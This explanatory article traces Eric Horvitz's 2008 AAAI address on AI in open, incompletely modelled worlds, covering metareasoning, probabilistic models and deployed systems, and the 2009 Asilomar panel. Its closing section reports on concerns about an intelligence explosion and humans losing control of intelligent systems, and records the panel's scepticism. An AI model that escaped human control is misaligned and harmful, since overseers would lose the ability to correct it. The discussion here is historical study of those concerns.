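# Eric Horvitz's 2008 AAAI Presidential Address, "Artificial Intelligence in the Open World"

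## Before 2008: from closed worlds to reasoning under limits

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who also holds a medical degree, was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. That July he opened AAAI's conference in Chicago with a presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World* (2008), on how a machine can act well in a world that its models describe only in part. He also announced a panel on the long-term future of AI. The conference programme credited him with a "lifelong interest in perception, reasoning, and action under uncertainty", and the technical half of the address draws on his work in that area and on the half-century of argument about rational decisions that preceded it.

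### The rational agent and the ant

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the argument its starting point in the 1940s. Their agent has a list of possible actions, a probability for each outcome an action might bring, and a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action *a* is then a weighted sum over its outcomes *o*:

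EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

The rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from a few conditions on preferences. One is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They proved that any agent whose choices meet the conditions behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. Decision theorists call the model normative because it describes how a consistent agent ought to choose, which may differ from how people actually choose.

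The model leaves out the time and effort the agent needs to work out the answer. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, objected in 1955 that real decision makers have limited knowledge, memory and time, and that a theory of their behaviour has to start from those limits. In his account, they "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. He called this view bounded rationality.

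Simon's best-known picture of it comes from *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant walking home across a beach takes an irregular path as it climbs dunes and goes around pebbles. Simon attributed the path's complexity to the beach, since the ant has only a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting past obstacles. He then defended the same hypothesis for human thinking, though he counted a person's stored memories as part of the environment. This was encouraging for people who wanted to build intelligent machines, because a few simple procedures might accomplish a lot. But Simon also remarked that the ant is easy to trap into deep detours, because it deals with each obstacle only as it meets it. Horvitz's later criticism of satisficing starts from roughly that weakness.

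### Closed worlds and the frame problem

Many early AI researchers followed Simon, set decision theory aside as too computationally demanding, and built programs that reason by logic from stored facts. Such a program needs a policy for statements it can neither prove nor refute. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the common policy the closed-world assumption. Under this assumption, the system treats any statement it cannot prove as false. In his example, if an airline database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

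The closed-world assumption removes the need to enter negative facts, which usually far outnumber positive ones, by hand. In another of Reiter's examples, a database lists which of four teachers teach which of three students, and someone wants to know who does *not* teach student B. Ordinary logic returns nobody, because the database contains no negative facts from which to prove an answer. The closed-world assumption supplies those facts, so the query returns the teachers not listed as teaching B.

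Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption requires a database with no gaps, which he thought was a reasonable requirement in most applications of the kind he had in mind. The assumption can also lead to contradictions. Suppose a database records only that Ann or Bob is in the building. The system can't prove that Ann is there or that Bob is, so it assumes both are absent, which contradicts the one fact it has. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a large class of simpler databases, in which no rule has a conclusion of the form "this or that". This class covers a good deal of practical use.

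A puzzle's author lists everything that matters, but outside puzzles and timetables, an entry can be missing for many reasons. If a hospital record doesn't mention an allergy, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked. A database can also lack the terms needed to describe a possibility. If it has no term for a strike or a volcanic eruption, it can't represent the possibility that one of them has grounded the flight, and no rule for treating missing statements as false or unknown can fix that. Horvitz's 2008 address is chiefly about this second kind of incompleteness.

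Logicians had already met a related difficulty in describing actions. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving, from facts written in a formal language, that they would lead to its goal. That requires a formal account of what each action changes. If a robot rolls from one room to another, the rule for rolling gives its new position, but the program cannot derive from that rule alone that the robot is still red or that the lamp is still on. One can add a statement for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but the number of statements grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. This is the technical form of the frame problem. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes it from a broader philosophical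 problem, which is roughly how a reasoner determines what is relevant to an action without first considering everything that is irrelevant.

The slides of Horvitz's 2008 address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, list two problems related to the frame problem. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition for an action to work (a car will start if it has fuel, a charged battery, no potato in the exhaust pipe, and so on without end). The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing all the action's effects. Researchers responded with nonmonotonic logics, in which a program draws a default conclusion and withdraws it when new facts arrive. These logics made exceptions manageable, but a default rule on its own doesn't specify how likely an exception is, and an agent needs that likelihood to choose between a risky action and a safe one.

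### Putting the missing detail into probabilities

In the 1960s and early 1970s, several medical teams built programs that used probability to diagnose heart disease, kidney failure and acute abdominal pain. They kept the arithmetic feasible by assuming that a patient has exactly one disease and that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known. Horvitz recounts in his Stanford dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), that the programs performed about as well as experts within their narrow areas. When researchers tried to cover more of medicine, the assumptions looked absurd and the number of probabilities grew enormously, so they turned to informal scoring schemes, such as the "certainty factors" of the infectious-disease program Mycin. Later analyses, some by Horvitz and his fellow student David Heckerman, found that several of these schemes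 imposed independence assumptions at least as strict as the old ones and only made them harder to see.

In the 1980s a group of researchers who met at workshops on "uncertainty in AI" brought probability back with a better notation, the belief network. The address illustrates it with a car that will not start. There are five variables: battery, fuel, fuel gauge, whether the engine turns over, and whether the car starts. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable needs only a table of its probabilities given its direct causes:

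p(B, F, T, G, S) = p(B) × p(F) × p(T | B) × p(G | F, B) × p(S | F, T)

If each variable has two values, a table of every combination needs 31 independent numbers, while the network needs 12. The network needs fewer because some variables have no arrow between them. Battery and fuel, for example, aren't connected because the battery's charge doesn't affect the fuel level. The network also supports the kind of inference a mechanic makes. An empty reading on the gauge could come from an empty tank or a dead battery. If the engine then turns over briskly, the battery is probably fine, and an empty tank becomes the more likely cause.

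The network's treatment of everything it leaves out matters most for the address. If, for illustration, the last table gives a car with fuel and a turning engine a 97 per cent chance of starting, the other 3 per cent covers fouled spark plugs, a blocked fuel line, the potato, and any number of causes that nobody listed. Horvitz's slide summarizes this policy as "Push unknown & unrepresented details into probabilities and propagate". The policy makes the qualification problem much less severe, because one can estimate a single number from experience instead of listing endless preconditions. But the estimate will be wrong when conditions differ from that experience, as in a city where someone has started putting potatoes in exhaust pipes, and nothing in the network will indicate why.

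### Bounded optimality and the value of thinking longer

Belief networks solved a problem of representation, but inference in them could still take too long. Gregory Cooper, another of Horvitz's Stanford collaborators, showed in 1987 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so in the worst case every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Horvitz started from this problem in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, a workshop paper of the same year. If delay is harmful, a crude rule of thumb can have a higher expected utility than a complete analysis, in which case decision theory itself favors the rule of thumb.

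Simon could have accepted that much, but he and Horvitz differed over how to choose the shortcut. Horvitz objected that satisficing methods "may stray far from the levels of utility" that a more careful analysis could reach, which matters a great deal in medical decisions. He proposed bounded optimality instead, which means designing a machine so that its behaviour has the highest expected utility its limits allow, given the problems it is likely to face. The idea had a precedent in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1952 distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from "type II", which counts them. Horvitz conceded that bounded optimality is hard to establish, because proving that a system has it may use up the time available, and that in practice one might have to settle for the best of a fixed set of known strategies.

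A machine can trade quality for time only if stopping a computation early still gives a useful result. Most algorithms of the day were all-or-nothing, giving nothing useful until they finished. Horvitz wanted flexible computation, meaning procedures whose partial answers improve steadily as they run and which reach the exact answer if they have long enough. When the deadline is uncertain, a useful intermediate result raises a procedure's expected utility by the probability that the deadline falls between that result and the final one, times the value of the intermediate result over having nothing. Flexibility also adds overhead, so an all-or-nothing method may do better when there is sure to be enough time.

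In his 1988 paper *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints*, Horvitz added that a partial answer can be good in several respects at once. The dissertation gives the example of a librarian with a half-sorted file of overdue borrowers. If the worst offenders are already at the top, the file may serve well even if the rest is out of order.

The flexible procedure for belief networks was *Bounded Conditioning*, by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper. It fixes the values of a few variables to break all the loops in the network, which splits a hard problem into many easy subproblems, one for each combination of values. It solves the most likely combinations first. The unsolved combinations can add only a limited amount to the final probability, so the program always has a lower and an upper bound on the answer, and the gap between them narrows as it works.

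There remains the question of when to stop. Horvitz treated it as one more decision under uncertainty, to which the ordinary theory applies. Reasoning about one's own reasoning in this way is metareasoning, and its central quantity is the expected value of computation:

expected value of computation = expected utility of the best action after computing − utility of the best action now − cost of delay

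An invented example shows how it works. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be sick, and the utilities are these:

| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 90 | 70 |
| Do not treat | 20 | 100 |

The current estimate is a 40 per cent chance of sickness. Treating has an expected value of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78, and not treating has an expected value of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68, so the best action now is to treat. Another minute of computing would change the estimate to either 10 or 70 per cent, with equal probability. The best choice would be not to treat at 10 per cent, with an expected value of 92, and to treat at 70 per cent, with an expected value of 84. The average of the two is 88, which is 10 more than the value of acting now, so the extra minute is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the value by less than 10.

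The two actions are equally good at a 30 per cent chance of sickness. If the extra minute could move the estimate only to 35 or 45 per cent, the doctor would treat in either case, the average would again be 78, and the minute would have no value even if the delay did no harm. A more precise probability is useful here only if it might change what the doctor does.

In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) applied the same structure to the case of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. Mechanical ventilation would save her if she is in respiratory failure, but would otherwise expose her to a long hospital stay and the risk of pneumonia. If she needs ventilation, its utility falls with every moment of delay. The team tested bounded conditioning on an intensive-care network of 37 variables, in which one way of breaking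 the loops gave 144 subproblems. On a computer of the day, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, whereas solving all 144 subproblems at about 12 seconds each would take nearly half an hour. In the sample cases they tried, the estimate could cross the treatment threshold well before the full computation was done. The results, which the team called preliminary, came from updates on single pieces of evidence and used utilities the team had estimated.

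Horvitz's dissertation describes Protos, the program that grew out of this work. In one breathing case, it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended action while the threshold still lay between its bounds, so it had no proof that its choice was right. With a lower cost of delay, it ran for 42 seconds and tightened the bounds enough to prove one of the choices better. The dissertation also works out an idealised version. If the quality of an answer after time *r* is 1 − e^(−kr) and delay costs *C* per second, the best time to stop is r = ln(k/C)/k, when the rate of improvement equals the cost per second. Doubling the cost of delay shortens the best running time but does not generally halve it.

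An obvious objection is that metareasoning also takes time, and that deciding how much of it to do would take more, and so on without end. Horvitz replied that this regress is a problem only if each level is as hard as the one below, and that the check on whether to keep thinking can be made very fast with a ready-made formula that looks one step ahead and deducts for its own running time. However, a one-step check will stop the machine when the next step cannot change the decision, even if the next five together could. Protos could look further ahead, but this took more computation. With Jack Breese, Horvitz also studied how to divide a fixed amount of time between reasoning about a problem and planning that reasoning, and concluded that planning deserves a large share in some cases and almost none in others.

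In all of this work, people set up the problem beforehand. They chose the 37 variables, the two possible actions and the four outcomes, and they measured how fast the bounds converge. Horvitz acknowledged in 1987 that the axioms of probability and utility "have nothing to say about the modeling process", including which propositions to represent and in how much detail. By 2008 this omission was central to his argument. Probabilistic systems could handle uncertainty about what they represented, and with metareasoning they could handle limits on their reasoning time, but they still largely could not take account of anything their designers had left out.

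## The address of July 2008: what AI needs in an open world

Horvitz gave the opening address at AAAI's Chicago conference, which ran from 13 to 17 July 2008. Both he and Microsoft keep the transcript and slides online. AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, had printed several earlier presidential addresses but apparently not this one, though later writers often cite it as if it had. The computer-science bibliography dblp does not list the address in the magazine's contents for 2008 (volume 29) or 2009 (volume 30), and AAAI's own collection of addresses from the magazine stops at 2000. Sara Reese Hedberg named the talk in a report on the conference that the magazine printed in spring 2009.

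### What "open" means

In logic, an open-world system drops the closed-world assumption. A statement can be true whether or not anyone knows it, so a missing entry means "unknown" instead of "false". Horvitz used the term more broadly, for systems that can deal with "assumed incompleteness in representations and inferences, not just in truth values".

Suppose a household robot has no entry on whether the kettle is switched on. Under the closed-world assumption, it concludes that the kettle is off. Under the open-world assumption used in logic, it concludes nothing and might go and look. Either way, its designers have already given it the concept of a kettle and the two states it can be in. A robot in Horvitz's open world must also allow for an appliance it has no category for, a kettle that behaves in a way none of its rules describe, and the chance that it stopped reasoning too soon. It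 should assume that such gaps exist before it runs into any of them.

A machine has no obvious way to represent that its representations are incomplete. A belief network can assign leftover probability to unlisted causes, but that probability is a single number with no structure. Horvitz spends much of the technical part of the talk looking for something better.

### Where to spend the effort

A machine with one problem and one deadline can use the expected value of computation to decide whether to keep thinking, but a machine that runs for years can also take another look at something, act at once, or learn something that will be useful only later. In his slides, Horvitz calls the coordination of sensing, reflection, action and learning an "attentional challenge", and puts the value of information and the value of learning alongside the value of computation. In principle all three are gains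 in expected utility, so a machine could compare them on one scale. But they depend on one another. A new camera image is worth nothing if there is no time to analyse it, and the analysis may be worth little until the image arrives. Evaluating each option separately can therefore mislead, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to evaluate.

Lifelong learning raises a similar problem over a longer period. Asking a person to label an object takes their time now, and the benefit is spread over later tasks. If a question takes ten seconds of someone's time and the answer saves half a second on each later task, the question is worthwhile only if the expected number of such tasks is more than twenty. The machine has to estimate that number before the tasks arise.

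Horvitz also wanted machines to treat problems as a stream. An idle machine could work on problems that are likely to come up, and a busy one might sometimes do a little less on the present problem to prepare for the next. A trauma surgeon may likewise keep an operation short because more patients are on the way. A machine could also learn from its reasoning on earlier problems. Horvitz's example was the satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that make a long formula true. Most runs of such a program may end quickly while a few go on almost indefinitely. Henry Kautz, Horvitz and others had trained models to predict from a run's early behaviour whether it would be long, so that the solver could abandon a long run and start again.

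The next challenge was how a machine could choose, without help, which goals, preferences, objects and relationships belong in its model of a given situation. Horvitz had found in 1987 that decision theory gave no guidance on this, and he now called it the "framing problem". Jack Breese, Robert Goldman, Michael Wellman and others had partly answered it with knowledge-based model construction, in which a program keeps a store of general rules with probabilities attached, none of which mentions a particular person. On Horvitz's slide, a patient called Tom arrives with a blood pressure of 144/90. The program finds one rule relating a reading and a patient's age to whether the pressure is abnormal, and another relating an abnormality to the diagnosis. It joins these into a small belief network for Tom and leaves out the rest of the store. This solves the problem of relevance quite neatly, but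 the network can contain only what someone has put in the store.

The last ability Horvitz discussed was recognising one's own ignorance, and he quoted Lao Tzu: "To know that you do not know is the best." He wanted systems to model their own competence, including when they tend to fail, and to model anomaly and surprise. His example of a system without such models was Sandstorm, a Carnegie Mellon University robot car that ran in a 2004 desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Sandstorm got stuck on a berm, a low bank of earth, and kept spinning its wheels until they smoked. A driver who feels the wheels turn while the view stays the same knows that something is wrong, even before knowing what. A fairly simple monitor could detect the problem by comparing the car's expected speed with its measured speed. Getting off the berm is harder, because the car needs a plan for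 a situation that its model does not contain.

Sandstorm was an old example by 2008. Chris Urmson, one of the main architects of the team's entries, spoke at the same conference about Boss. AAAI's programme describes Boss as the winner of a 60-mile race among human-driven cars and other robots.

### Unseen aircraft and toppling blocks

An ordinary belief network has a fixed list of variables, so its author has to know in advance what exists. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) removed this requirement with BLOG (Bayesian logic), a language for writing probability models in which it is uncertain how many objects exist and whether two observations concern the same object.

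*Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) starts with an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, reports its colour, puts it back and draws again, and one report in five is wrong. The BLOG model describes how to generate a possible world. It picks a random number of balls, six on average, and gives each a colour. For each draw, it then picks one of the balls and generates a report. Inference works backwards from the reports to the unobserved facts.

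The arithmetic is easy if there happen to be exactly six balls. Before any report, the probability that two draws picked the same ball is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The probability of two blue reports is

same ball: 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34

different balls: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Two blue reports therefore raise the probability of a repeat to about 21 per cent, while one blue and one green lower it to about 11 per cent. When the number of balls is unknown, the program has to average over all possible numbers, and the reports also change how likely each number is.

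The same approach works for radar. A screen shows identical blips, some of them false alarms, and an aircraft may fail to produce a blip at any given moment. Milch's model first samples the number of aircraft. At each time step, it moves each aircraft based on its previous position and velocity. The aircraft then produces a blip with a probability that depends on where it is and how it is moving. The model also adds false alarms. Finally, it gives each blip a measured position, which for a real aircraft is near the true one. Given the blips on an actual screen, one can then ask how many aircraft there are, which blips come from the same one, and whether the radar has missed any altogether.

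Horvitz presented this work under the heading "Reasoning about …and Expecting the Unknown". It lets a program reason about objects it has never detected, but only objects of a known type. In BLOG, every object in every possible world must come from a statement in the model, and the radar model has statements only for aircraft and blips. If a weather balloon drifts past, the program has to interpret it as a slow aircraft or a run of false alarms. The proofs in Milch's thesis also cover only discrete variables, so they don't apply to the radar model, which has continuous positions, although the software can run it.

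*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, by Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, deals with a different kind of ignorance, in which the agent can see every object but has to learn what its actions do. Since the early 1970s, AI researchers had tested planning programs on imaginary blocks that always stack neatly. Pasula and colleagues used a physics simulator in which blocks vary in size, piles fall over, and the robot's gripper can handle only medium-sized blocks, and not reliably.

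The agent learns rules that give the probability of each result of an action in given circumstances. In one illustration, an attempt to pick up a block that is resting on another succeeds with probability 0.7 and changes nothing with probability 0.1. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of "noise", which means any outcome the rule does not describe. A tall stack can collapse into too many arrangements to list, so noise covers them all. A default rule, also with a noise outcome, applies wherever no other rule does.

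A program that can call anything noise might never learn anything, so Pasula and colleagues made noise expensive. The learner tries to maximise

score = Σ log P(observed result) − 0.5 × (number of conditions and effects in the rules)

and any particular result that it attributes to noise gets a tiny probability, one in ten million in their worked example. The example has three attempts to put one block on another. Twice the target already has a block on top of it, and the moving block lands once on that upper block and once on the table. In the third attempt the target is clear and the block lands where it should. The learner begins by treating all three results as noise, which costs 7 points each (the logarithms are to base 10) and gives a score of −21. It then adds or changes one rule at a time, and the score rises to −10.443, −10.102 and finally −4.602. By then it has one rule for covered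 targets, with two equally likely results, and another for clear targets, with one certain result. The three observations now cost only 0.602 points, and the eight conditions and effects in the rules cost the other 4.

The program can also add to its own vocabulary. From the relation "on" it can define "above", as a chain of blocks each on the next, and from "above" it can define the top of a stack, which matters because a gripper that comes down towards a buried block usually grabs the top one instead. The program keeps a new concept only if the rules it learns use it. This is the closest that any system in the talk comes to extending its own frame, although every new concept is a combination of relations that people supplied. The agent always receives a complete and correct description of the scene, which Pasula and colleagues called "a very strong, and ultimately indefensible assumption",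 and it cannot handle hidden objects. BLOG can, but its vocabulary is fixed, and an open-world agent of the kind Horvitz described would need both abilities at once.

Horvitz also showed a Stanford robot that used what it had learned from earlier doors to open unfamiliar ones.

### Streets without sensors and callers without patience

In the second part of the talk, "open world" has its everyday meaning of the world outside the laboratory. The largest example was ClearFlow, Microsoft's system for routing drivers around traffic. TechRadar's *Microsoft's Clearflow aims to beat traffic* traces the idea to a day when Horvitz turned off a jammed Seattle freeway and found the side streets just as bad. Simpler routing systems knew about jams only on the highways that had sensors. In effect they made the closed-world assumption about traffic, since they took the lack of a reported jam on any other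 street to mean that traffic there was flowing freely.

To fill the gap, Horvitz's team needed to know how traffic on unmeasured streets varies with traffic on measured ones. Microsoft Research's *Machine Learning and Intelligence for Sensing, Inferring, and Forecasting Traffic Flows* describes how the team collected GPS recordings from volunteers, buses and paratransit vehicles (minibuses for disabled passengers). According to Horvitz's slides, the collection covered about four and a half years, 20,000 trips and 300,000 kilometres by the time of the address. A New York Times article from that April, which KDnuggets (2008) excerpted, gives lower totals of 16,500 trips and 125,000 miles (about 200,000 kilometres) for the data behind the model.

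The system used these recordings to learn how to estimate traffic speed on a street from the street's characteristics. International Business Times' *Microsoft Introduces Technology to Avoid Traffic Jams* mentions the number of lanes, the number of intersections per mile, the kinds of shops nearby and the street's relation to the closest highway. The team then applied the Seattle models to other cities and combined them with live readings from highway sensors there. Microsoft launched the service in 72 North American cities in April 2008, and it assigned speeds to about 60 million street segments every few minutes.

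ClearFlow therefore had to estimate speeds on streets in Miami or Toronto that no volunteer had driven. It assumed that side streets near a jammed highway behave much as they do in Seattle, which seems better than assuming they are empty. The slides are good evidence that the method could run at this scale. They compare a default route through Chicago with ClearFlow's but give no figures for the time drivers saved, so they provide little evidence of how well it worked.

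Horvitz's interest in surprise had appeared in an earlier traffic project called Smartphlow. Thousands of Microsoft employees used this phone service, which could alert commuters when it predicted unusually heavy or light traffic for the time of day. To do this, it needed a model of what commuters expected. Sandstorm lacked a different ability, which was to detect when events departed from its own predictions.

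The telephone example comes nearer to a machine that can detect its own limits. Microsoft employees called colleagues through VoiceDialer, a speech system that had to identify the requested name from more than 20,000. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, examined about 60,000 logged calls. VoiceDialer connected the caller to the right person in only 45 per cent of them. In a quarter the caller asked for an operator, in 13 per cent the caller hung up, and in most of the others the system itself transferred the call to an operator. Its accuracy also fell whenever staff stopped tuning it for a while, because its closed list of names went out of date as people joined and left the company.

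Horvitz and Paek left the speech system as it was and added a second layer that predicts how each call will end and how long it will take. This layer uses clues such as the recogniser's confidence scores for its best guesses and whether the same name keeps turning up among them. After the caller's first attempt at a name, it predicted the outcome correctly 86 per cent of the time, 17 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. At each step of the call, the system compares how long the call is expected to take if the caller carries on and if the system transfers the call immediately.

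Suppose, as an invented example, that the speech system needs 40 more seconds and fails 40 per cent of the time, after which the caller must join the queue for an operator. If the queue takes *q* seconds, continuing with the speech system takes 40 + 0.4 × *q* seconds on average, and an immediate transfer takes *q* seconds.

| Queue for an operator | Carry on with the speech system | Transfer at once |
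|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 64 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 88 seconds | 120 seconds |

The caller should go straight to an operator if the queue is the shorter one, and try the machine first if it is the longer one. The two options are equally good when the queue is about 67 seconds. If the failure rate fell to 20 per cent, this threshold would drop to 50 seconds. The best time to transfer a caller therefore depends on both how many operators are working and how good the machine is, so a fixed rule such as "transfer after four mistakes" cannot be right for every hour of the day.

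Horvitz and Paek tested their policy only by replaying logged calls. In the replays, it shortened calls on average and transferred fewer callers early as the assumed queue grew longer. The basic version assumes that operators never make mistakes and that one more transfer does not noticeably lengthen the queue. It counts only time, though the paper sketches a fuller version that adds the caller's frustration, the operator's cost and the loss when someone hangs up. The predictions are based on past calls, so the system can recognise the kinds of trouble seen in those calls but may make wrong predictions with high confidence when it meets a new kind.

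Horvitz hoped that combining separately developed parts, such as vision, speech and planning, would expose problems that don't appear when each part runs alone. His team's Receptionist combined such parts in an animated character that used a camera and microphones to work out which visitors were together and whom to address.

The talk does not supply a general method for building such systems. Its examples reflect a common outlook, and most of them use probability, but in each the designers had to guess what sort of thing would be missing: more aircraft, an odd result, a street's speed, a failed call. Horvitz also does not propose a way to measure whether one system copes with the unexpected better than another. The closest he came was to praise the Semantic Robot Vision Challenge, a contest in which robots with web access searched an unfamiliar room for listed items such as a scientific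 calculator and a DVD of *Shrek*. The contest tested whether robots could recognise objects without special preparation, but a robot could do well at it and still be unable to cope with an unexpected problem such as getting stuck on a berm.

### Responsibilities, and a field in pieces

Putting AI into the world also brought responsibilities, and Horvitz named privacy, democracy and freedom among the things at stake. Privacy was a concern in his own traffic research, since years of GPS trails reveal where people live and whom they visit. Microsoft Research describes one response, a "privacy budget", under which a system identifies the most informative readings and limits what it collects from each volunteer. The last responsibility Horvitz listed was the long-term future of AI, the subject of the panel he announced.

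Horvitz ended by discussing how AI researchers had specialized. By 2008 people working on vision, language, robotics, machine learning and search had their own conferences and often didn't attend one another's. He defended this, though it might look like the break-up of AI, particularly after a talk that had asked for whole agents. He borrowed a story that Herbert Simon had told in 1947, in which someone asks three bricklayers what they are doing. One is laying bricks, another is building a wall, and the third is helping to build a great cathedral. All three may be doing the same work, and a specialist who improves one component can also be contributing to a larger project. The comparison is a little generous, because cathedral builders have someone to coordinate their work. Horvitz's closing slides, captioned "In the Distance, Through the Mist", seem to allow for this.

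## The Asilomar panel of 2008–2009

Horvitz announced the panel in the part of his address about responsibilities. A program with an incomplete model of the world does little harm in a laboratory, but one that routes traffic or advises doctors can harm people who had no say in its design. Horvitz therefore wanted AI researchers to consider the effects of their work, including effects that might be decades away, and to ask what they could usefully do in advance. He gave a more defensive reason in an interview for the 2009 New York Times article "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". He felt that so many people were voicing concern about intelligent machines that the field would eventually have to make "some sort of statement or assessment".

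Under its terms of reference, which AAAI keeps on its website, the panel had to consider what successes AI might have and when, including machines that match or surpass human abilities. It had to respond to concerns about people losing control of such machines, and to look at the economic, legal and ethical problems they might bring. It also had to consider preparations, such as guidelines for research or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. AAAI promised that the panel's report would address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about the long term.

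### The members and the meeting

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The other 23 members were Alan Mackworth, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Craig Boutilier, David McAllester, David Parkes, David Waltz, Diana Spears, Edwina Rissland, Greg Cooper, Manuela Veloso, Margaret Boden, Michael Wellman, Milind Tambe, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone, Sarit Kraus, Sebastian Thrun, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Toru Ishida. Nearly all were prominent AI researchers. Cooper had developed bounded conditioning with Horvitz, and Wellman had worked on the knowledge-based model construction that the address describes.

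The panel members divided into three groups. McAllester, who headed a computer-science institute in Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Tambe, of the University of Southern California, chaired the group on the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances, and Waltz, of Columbia University, chaired the group on ethical and legal challenges. After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009. The New York Times gave the date as 25 February, but AAAI is the better authority because it organised the meeting. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 of the 25 members.

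Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, criticized the choice of members early on, pointing out that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. Both belonged to that community, which studies how to build machines that make moral decisions. The panel also had no member known for predicting runaway machine intelligence. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018), Horvitz had intended "a largely field-internal reflection", which explains the selection. Without a committed advocate of the runaway-intelligence argument, which came mostly from outside the field, the panel was less well placed to judge it than to judge what AI could do in 2009.

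The panel's work became public in three steps that summer. On 15 July, Horvitz and Selman moderated an hour-long session in Pasadena at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, where panelists presented highlights of their discussions to other scientists. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists six other speakers, among them Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester. John Markoff's New York Times article followed ten days later. In August the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published the panel's first written report, a short interim one titled *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

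### The allusion to 1975

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of moving genes from one organism to another. They had halted some experiments because they worried about the hazards, and the meeting produced guidelines under which the work could continue. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". But they also liked its association with scientists taking responsibility for their work, and they hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'.

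The chairs saw no further similarity to the biologists' meeting. The biologists met during a moratorium and had to make an urgent decision about a technique that was developing fast. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, at a time when Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* was in print and a film of the same name was forthcoming. The chairs still saw some reasons to meet when they did, because real-world applications were multiplying and ready-made toolkits would soon give AI methods to many developers outside the research community.

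Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, offered a different reason in The New York Times. He thought scientists should talk to the public before opinions harden, because once they do, as happened with genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other". His argument doesn't depend on how fast a technology is moving, and slow progress, if anything, makes his advice easier to follow.

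Markoff also reported that the scientists were debating whether to limit some research, and that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory. The interim report contains neither idea. Using such a laboratory would have been a real parallel with 1975, since biologists handle dangerous organisms that way.

### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

The main idea McAllester's group considered came from I. J. Good, the statistician whose distinction between two types of rationality had anticipated bounded optimality. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and the machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".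 He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the name "the Singularity" for the moment of takeoff, and Kurzweil wrote about it enthusiastically, expecting it to bring longer lives and great wealth. Markoff had learned of Good's role from Horvitz, as he explained in a comment under *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post about Markoff's article. Good died on 5 April 2009, six weeks after the Asilomar meeting.

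Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group recommended telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and drawing attention back to problems people could act on sooner. In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panelists had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist.

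The interim report attributes these radical expectations to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors. AAAI's terms of reference had credited the central argument to Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker, but the interim report does not mention him. The only writers on the subject it names are Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov. A reader who first encountered the idea there could easily take it for popular speculation.

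The chairs gave no probability or time frame for the outcomes they called unlikely, and hardly any reasons. The closest they came to an argument was their remark about disappointing progress. This was good evidence at the time that self-improving machines were not close, but much weaker evidence about later decades, because a slow field can speed up, and Good's argument is about such a change of pace.

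Although the panelists evidently did not expect AI systems to take over the world, they shared a sense that researchers should find better ways of "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so as to reduce surprises. An engineer can check a simple controller in every state it might enter, but a system that learns and works in an open world will meet situations its designers never listed, and tests can cover only a sample of them.

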